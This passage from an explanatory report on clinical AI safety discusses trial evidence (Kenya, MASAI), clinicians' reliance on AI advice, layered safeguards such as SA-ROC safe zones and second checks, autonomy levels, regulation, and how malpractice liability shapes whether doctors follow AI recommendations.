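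Benefits are just as hard to detect. If a 13% reduction in treatment errors led to a 13% reduction in failures, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. A trial would need about 128,000 patients in total to detect that drop, including the allowance for officers. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

A larger trial with the same outcome measure could still miss an increase in deaths, because the definition of treatment failure counts a return visit for a lingering cough and a death equally. If the AI prevented 20 return visits and caused five deaths, the number of failures would go down. Counting deaths and hospital admissions separately avoids this, but only 31 patients in the Kenyan trial died or were admitted. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency care on arrival, for whom both good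 and bad advice might have mattered most. Its 14 days of follow-up were too short to show most of the harm from missing a chronic disease.

### A screening trial with more than 100,000 women

In the larger MASAI trial, whose accuracy figures appeared earlier, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

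The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. Radiologists missed some of these at screening, so the rate is a closer measure of harm than the number of cancers found. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
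| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. But the researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would be acceptable, and the whole confidence interval was below that limit. An increase of 20% would have meant about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women. The Kenyan trial had no such limit, so although it found no safety signal, it could not show that care with the AI was at least nearly as safe as care without it.

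MASAI's result cannot be credited to calibrated reliance alone, because the software also determined how many radiologists read each image. In an invented example, one radiologist finds 70% of cancers, and two working independently find 91%. If the software gives 90 of 100 cancers the top score, two radiologists read those 90 and one reads the other ten, and together they find about 89. If the software gives only 70 of the cancers the top score, they find about 85. Four more women have a missed cancer, although each radiologist is as skilled as before and responds to the software in the same way.

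A radiologist reading alone might also be less careful when the score is low, so the same woman would lose both the second reader and some of the first reader's attention. MASAI tested the score and the radiologists together and found that the combination worked well, which is what a screening service most needs to know. A service with a different threshold or less careful radiologists could not assume the same result.

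### Studies that measure reliance and outcomes together

Few studies connect reliance on AI to patient harm. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covered 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Only 57 measured trust, mostly by asking clinicians about it, and six measured whether that trust was calibrated, so at most six could have examined both calibration and patient outcomes.

Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions used patient outcomes to define success, even though such outcomes would be most expected there. About 86% of all 140 studies reported positive results, but mostly for measures such as accuracy, speed or acceptance by clinicians. The review warns against reading this figure as an estimate of clinical benefit.

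Trials like those in Kenya and Sweden also cannot isolate the effect of reliance, because they randomise access to the software. Their results combine the quality of the advice, the clinicians' reliance on it and everything that follows. To separate out reliance, researchers would have to give all the clinicians the same software and randomly give half of them something that improves their reliance, such as training or a warning light. The trials of such aids described earlier used written cases, so they could not measure harm to patients.

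A trial of this kind would have to be very large. Suppose a tool reduced treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.75% with ordinary reliance, and to 1.5% with much better reliance. Detecting the difference between 1.75% and 1.5% would take about 40,000 patients per group, and more after accounting for each clinician seeing many patients. A trial on a hospital ward where serious harm is more common could use fewer patients.

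## Safeguards that do not depend on the clinician's judgement

Safety engineers assume that any safeguard will sometimes fail, so they put several barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. On this system-safety view, a clinician's judgement is one of these barriers. In *AI in Medical Devices*, Gourabathini argues that patient safety depends on how algorithms, data, clinical workflows and human decisions interact.

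How much a second barrier helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose software gives wrong advice in 50 of 1,000 cases. The clinician misses 40% of these errors, and so does a pharmacist who checks the resulting orders. If their misses are independent:

errors reaching patients = 50 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8

Without the pharmacist's check, 20 errors would reach patients. All 20 would still reach them if the pharmacist missed the same errors as the clinician.

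Two people's errors are likely to overlap when they read the same record or see the same advice. Michael Bernstein, a Brown University researcher who studies radiologists' use of AI, told AJMC (2026) that an AI's mistake can cause radiologists to misread a case they had read correctly without it. A second radiologist who sees the same false mark from the AI may be misled too.

### Keeping software to the cases it handles well

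A hospital can restrict software to cases in which it has proved reliable. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SA-ROC, a "safety-aware" version of the ROC curve. Clinicians choose how often positive results must be right and how often negative results must be right. The method then uses past cases to find two cut-off scores, a high one above which positive results meet their target and a low one below which negative results meet theirs. The software may act alone on cases in these two "safe zones", but a clinician must review every case in the "gray zone" between them.

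Kim and colleagues tested two FDA-cleared mammography programs on 1,000 past cases. They set the target at 100%, so that the low safe zone could not contain any cancers.

| | AUC | Cases ruled out with no cancer missed |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.928 | 167 |
| Program 2 | 0.882 | 290 |

The program that ranked cases better overall, as measured by AUC, could safely rule out far fewer of them. AUC reflects all the scores, but at a 100% target the low safe zone must end below the lowest-scoring cancer, so one cancer with a very low score can shrink the zone drastically.

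The record of no missed cancers gives limited reassurance, because the method sets the cut-off at the lowest score of any cancer in the test data. Suppose those data contain 100 cancers. If future patients resemble past ones, the next cancer has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring lower than all 100. A service that screens 100,000 women, 800 of whom have cancer, could then expect about eight of the cancers to fall below the cut-off, where no radiologist reads the images. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that cut-offs near 100% rest on few cases and may be unstable.

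A lower target creates another problem because it applies to the average across the whole zone. Suppose none of the 900 lowest-scoring women have cancer, but nine of the next 50 do. Negative results for all 950 women would be right 99.05% of the time, which meets a 99% target, even though 18% of the last 50 have cancer. A hospital should therefore also check reliability near the cut-off.

In the low safe zone, radiologists had flagged many healthy women, so letting the software decide there could spare some of them needless tests. In the gray zone, both the radiologists and the software performed poorly. SA-ROC therefore directs clinicians' attention to the right cases, but clinicians are also more likely to make the same errors as the software in those cases.

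### Second checks and safe defaults

An independent check works best against errors that the clinician and the software share when it uses different evidence. A blood test can reveal what a physician and a language model both missed in the notes, whereas a second model reading the same notes may repeat the mistake. If a person does the check, they should reach their own answer before seeing the software's.

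Hospitals can't repeat every decision, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to check. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes triggers that include severe or irreversible harm, time pressure, and uncertainty or conflict. Severity and irreversibility are useful triggers because they don't require anyone to suspect an error. A hospital could require a second check of every chemotherapy dose, even when the physician and the software agree.

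A safe default limits the harm when nobody responds. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, would let an AI take a physical action only if people could recover from its failures. They ask whether someone can detect the failure, interrupt it, reverse it or compensate for it, and keep its consequences within bounds. Their proposal concerns machines such as surgical robots, but the same questions apply to a drug order.

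Doing nothing can be an unsafe default when nobody responds to an alert. The sepsis program described earlier flags 180 patients, half of whom have sepsis. If 18 of those flags went unanswered, leaving the patients untreated would cause 180 units of harm using the earlier weights, while treating them all would cause nine. But automatic treatment could give an antibiotic to someone with an allergy that the record omits. A better default might be to page a second physician after 15 minutes, which would take little effort and leave both options available.

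### Local tests, monitoring and incident reports

Testing software on each group of a hospital's own patients reveals errors that an average hides, and can also expose practical problems that calibration does not. *Designing Safety Specifications for Clinical AI* sets explicit requirements for clinical models and reports that some models with well-calibrated probabilities still exceeded limits on the number of alerts. It also reports gaps in fairness between groups that appeared in one dataset but not another. If a hospital has too few patients in a group to test the software, it can withhold the software's advice for that group until it has more data.

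Hospitals may soon have less information about the predictive tools they use. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), from 28 December a US federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform. A draft law in Utah would instead require hospitals to obtain this information before they use a tool, and to record which version they run, which patients they use it on, who may act on its output and who is told about failures.

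Monitoring protects patients from drift only if someone has the authority to suspend the software. The limits that trigger a suspension are best set in advance, before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad week. For example, the two London screening services together screened about 1,400 women a week and expected the software to recall 6.5% of them. They could have agreed to pause it if the recall rate passed 9% in any week. Chance alone would almost never push the weekly rate that high. If the underlying rate rose to 12%, the software would exceed the limit almost every week.

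Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, such as a test that the software never suggests. But someone has to notice the problem first, so reports often miss errors that clinicians and software share. Clinicians who expect blame also have a reason not to report the problems they do notice. Mingels and Penders (2026) re-analysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, and found that the clinicians had little legal or organisational support for responding to errors.

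### Confirming an order the software prepared

In November 2026, Liu and Liu proposed the five levels of autonomy described at the start, from A0 to A4. A level applies to one task and action in one workflow, so the same product can be at A1 when it suggests an antibiotic and at A2 when it prepares the order for approval. At A2, that approval must be informed and specific to the patient. At A3 and above, the software can act without such approval.

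Liu and Liu would require an "autonomy safety case" to justify the level a hospital chooses. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* explains that a safety case links claims about a system to arguments and evidence, and sets out when to narrow or withdraw the system's authority. For the sepsis program at A2, one claim might be that physicians catch most wrong orders before approving them. The evidence could be a test with planted errors during night shifts in that department. The case could also specify that the program goes back to giving advice if each physician has more than a certain number of orders to review. Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether hospitals can use their framework and whether it improves care.

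Human confirmation at A2 prevents the system from acting alone, but confirming an order may catch fewer problems than writing one. A physician who writes an order has to choose the drug, work out the dose and perhaps look up the patient's weight, and any of these steps may reveal a problem. With a prepared order, the physician only has to click a button. A brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes that hospitals often adopt AI to reduce clinicians' workload, and that clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to gain that benefit.

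A hospital can learn little from approval records about whether physicians catch wrong orders. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prepared orders are wrong. A physician who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%, and one who catches half of the errors and rejects nothing else has a rate of 99%. The hospital would need to know which orders were wrong to tell how well each physician was checking them.

Utah's draft addresses part of this problem. As Nonalgorithmic describes it, "meaningful review" requires a licensed clinician to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample does not count, nor does letting the action go ahead unless the clinician stops it. The draft also excludes review by someone with too many outputs, too little time or too little information. Forty orders in an hour would leave 90 seconds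 for each, which may be enough for a repeat prescription but not for a complicated patient with sepsis.

### What the rules assume about clinicians

The FDA uses the criterion of independent review, described at the start, to help decide which software to exclude from regulation as a medical device. Image-reading software does not qualify. For other software, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the product or its labelling state its intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated it.

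McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) explains that the January 2026 revision lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Some software that offers a single recommendation can now qualify, provided that only one is clinically appropriate. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the revision also removed a discussion of automation bias and time pressure from the criterion about supporting a professional's decision. However, National Law Review notes that the FDA now considers time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation.

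Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of a high-risk system to enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, override its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

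The American and European rules both depend on assumptions about behaviour that researchers have tested.

| Assumption | What clinicians did |
|---|---|
| Seeing the basis of advice exposes its errors | When a source seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions |
| Knowing about automation bias protects against it | Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored 14 points lower when the advice contained planted errors |
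| People who can override wrong advice will do so | Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations |
| Clinicians have time to review | Emergency physicians opened the SHAKED system less often with each hour of a shift |

The rules may still be useful despite these results. Physicians did resist wrong answers from CORA when they saw no support for those answers, and a clinician who can't see the basis of advice or override it has no chance of correcting it. But the rules mostly require the conditions for good review, and the experiments show that clinicians often miss errors even under those conditions. Regulators could partly address this by asking developers to test how many planted errors typical users catch in the time they would normally have.

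### How liability can reward agreement

Whether a clinician follows advice also depends on what happens if the decision turns out badly. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on experiments in which members of the public acted as jurors. In one, which Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible damage. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The stated error rates come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

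| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | About 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and only 1% of its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but was much more likely to lose the case after disagreeing with the AI than after agreeing with it. A second scenario, about a missed lung cancer, gave a similar result, and 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer.

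It is partly reasonable for jurors to blame a radiologist more for ignoring a correct warning, because the flag was evidence and a careful radiologist should have looked again. But jurors also reacted oddly to the error rate. If half of an AI's flags are correct, a flag is a strong reason to suspect a bleed, even after a radiologist has seen nothing on the scan. Yet jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew this error rate than when they knew nothing about the AI's errors.

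Courts also see a biased sample of overrides. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 1,000 flags and is right about 990. Only the ten patients with a missed bleed have reason to sue, because she spared the other 990 a needless test. If a missed bleed does 50 times the harm of a needless follow-up, the threshold formula given earlier puts her threshold for ordering the follow-up at about 2%, as for the lung clots. If fear of a lawsuit doubles the weight she gives to a missed bleed, her threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1%. Patients with a risk between 1% and 2% then get tests that do more harm than good on average. Her RAIR might rise and her RSR fall, even though her opinion of the AI had not changed.

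Liability does not always favour following the AI's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm. An AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. The study included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

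Americans rated the reasonableness of doctors' decisions on a seven-point scale. When the AI recommended a standard dose, they gave doctors who accepted the advice 5.45 and those who rejected it 4.74. The German physicians' ratings were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings in all three groups. These results replicate *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). On this evidence, the legal pressure to agree with the AI is greatest when it recommends standard care. That pressure could harm an unusual patient whose doctor has good reason to depart from standard care.

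All of these studies used short written cases in which the patient had already been harmed, and none included lawyers or jury deliberation. Real lawsuits involving AI are still scarce. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), the head of a large American malpractice insurer reports having seen almost none. Still, physicians may act on fear of a lawsuit long before courts settle the question.

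Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result can reduce the blame a radiologist receives. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 people. Almost 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. This gives hospitals a legal reason to have clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice, although the extra reading takes time and, as shown earlier, answering first can make people reject good advice.

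Another remedy is to change who is liable for harm. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association wants laws that shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. Researchers at Johns Hopkins have warned that assistive AI can place an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians (Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025). A legal shield could relieve that burden, but a complete one would also weaken clinicians' incentive to check the AI's advice.

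Utah's draft offers a compromise by presuming that a clinician who acted on wrong advice met the standard of care, unless something in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. This separates errors that clinicians could not have detected from those they overlooked, which is close to the distinction between the first two premises of the argument for calibrated reliance. The hospital and the developer get no such protection, which makes sense because they choose, configure and monitor the software.

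But the presumption, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, protects clinicians who act on wrong advice and not those who reject correct advice. This would give a physician who is unsure about a flag one more reason to follow it. Protecting well-documented overrides in the same way would remove that imbalance.

### What extra barriers cost

Every safeguard takes time or money, and some can harm patients. A second check delays treatment, a strict limit on use withholds advice that would usually have been right, and people learn to dismiss a warning that appears too often. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) accounts for two of these drawbacks in its measure of an alert system by requiring a minimum share of alerts to be true and capping the number of alerts at what hospital staff can handle.

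Zhai (2026) argues in *From digital servitude to AI residents* that software should slow clinicians down only at high-risk steps. A calculation supports this. Suppose a five-minute check catches half of the errors it covers, and 20 of 1,000 orders are wrong. Checking every order takes 83 hours and catches ten errors, or one every 8.3 hours. If half of the errors are among the 100 riskiest orders, checking only those takes 8.3 hours and catches five, or one every 1.7 hours. The hospital misses five more errors but frees 75 hours for other care. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious those five errors are and what clinicians do with the time.

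A more radical objection is that clinician review may itself cause harm. According to Medical Economics, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 argues that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. The CORA results fit this view, since physicians would have done better by always following the system. As models improve, requiring a clinician to approve every decision could cause more errors than it prevents.

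The objection is strongest for narrow tasks on which many tests have shown the software to be better than clinicians, including on the errors that matter most, and weaker where clinicians have information the software lacks. It applies only to the clinician's review of individual decisions. If software acted without that review, a hospital would depend even more on reliability limits, safe defaults, tests in each patient group and someone with the authority to switch it off.
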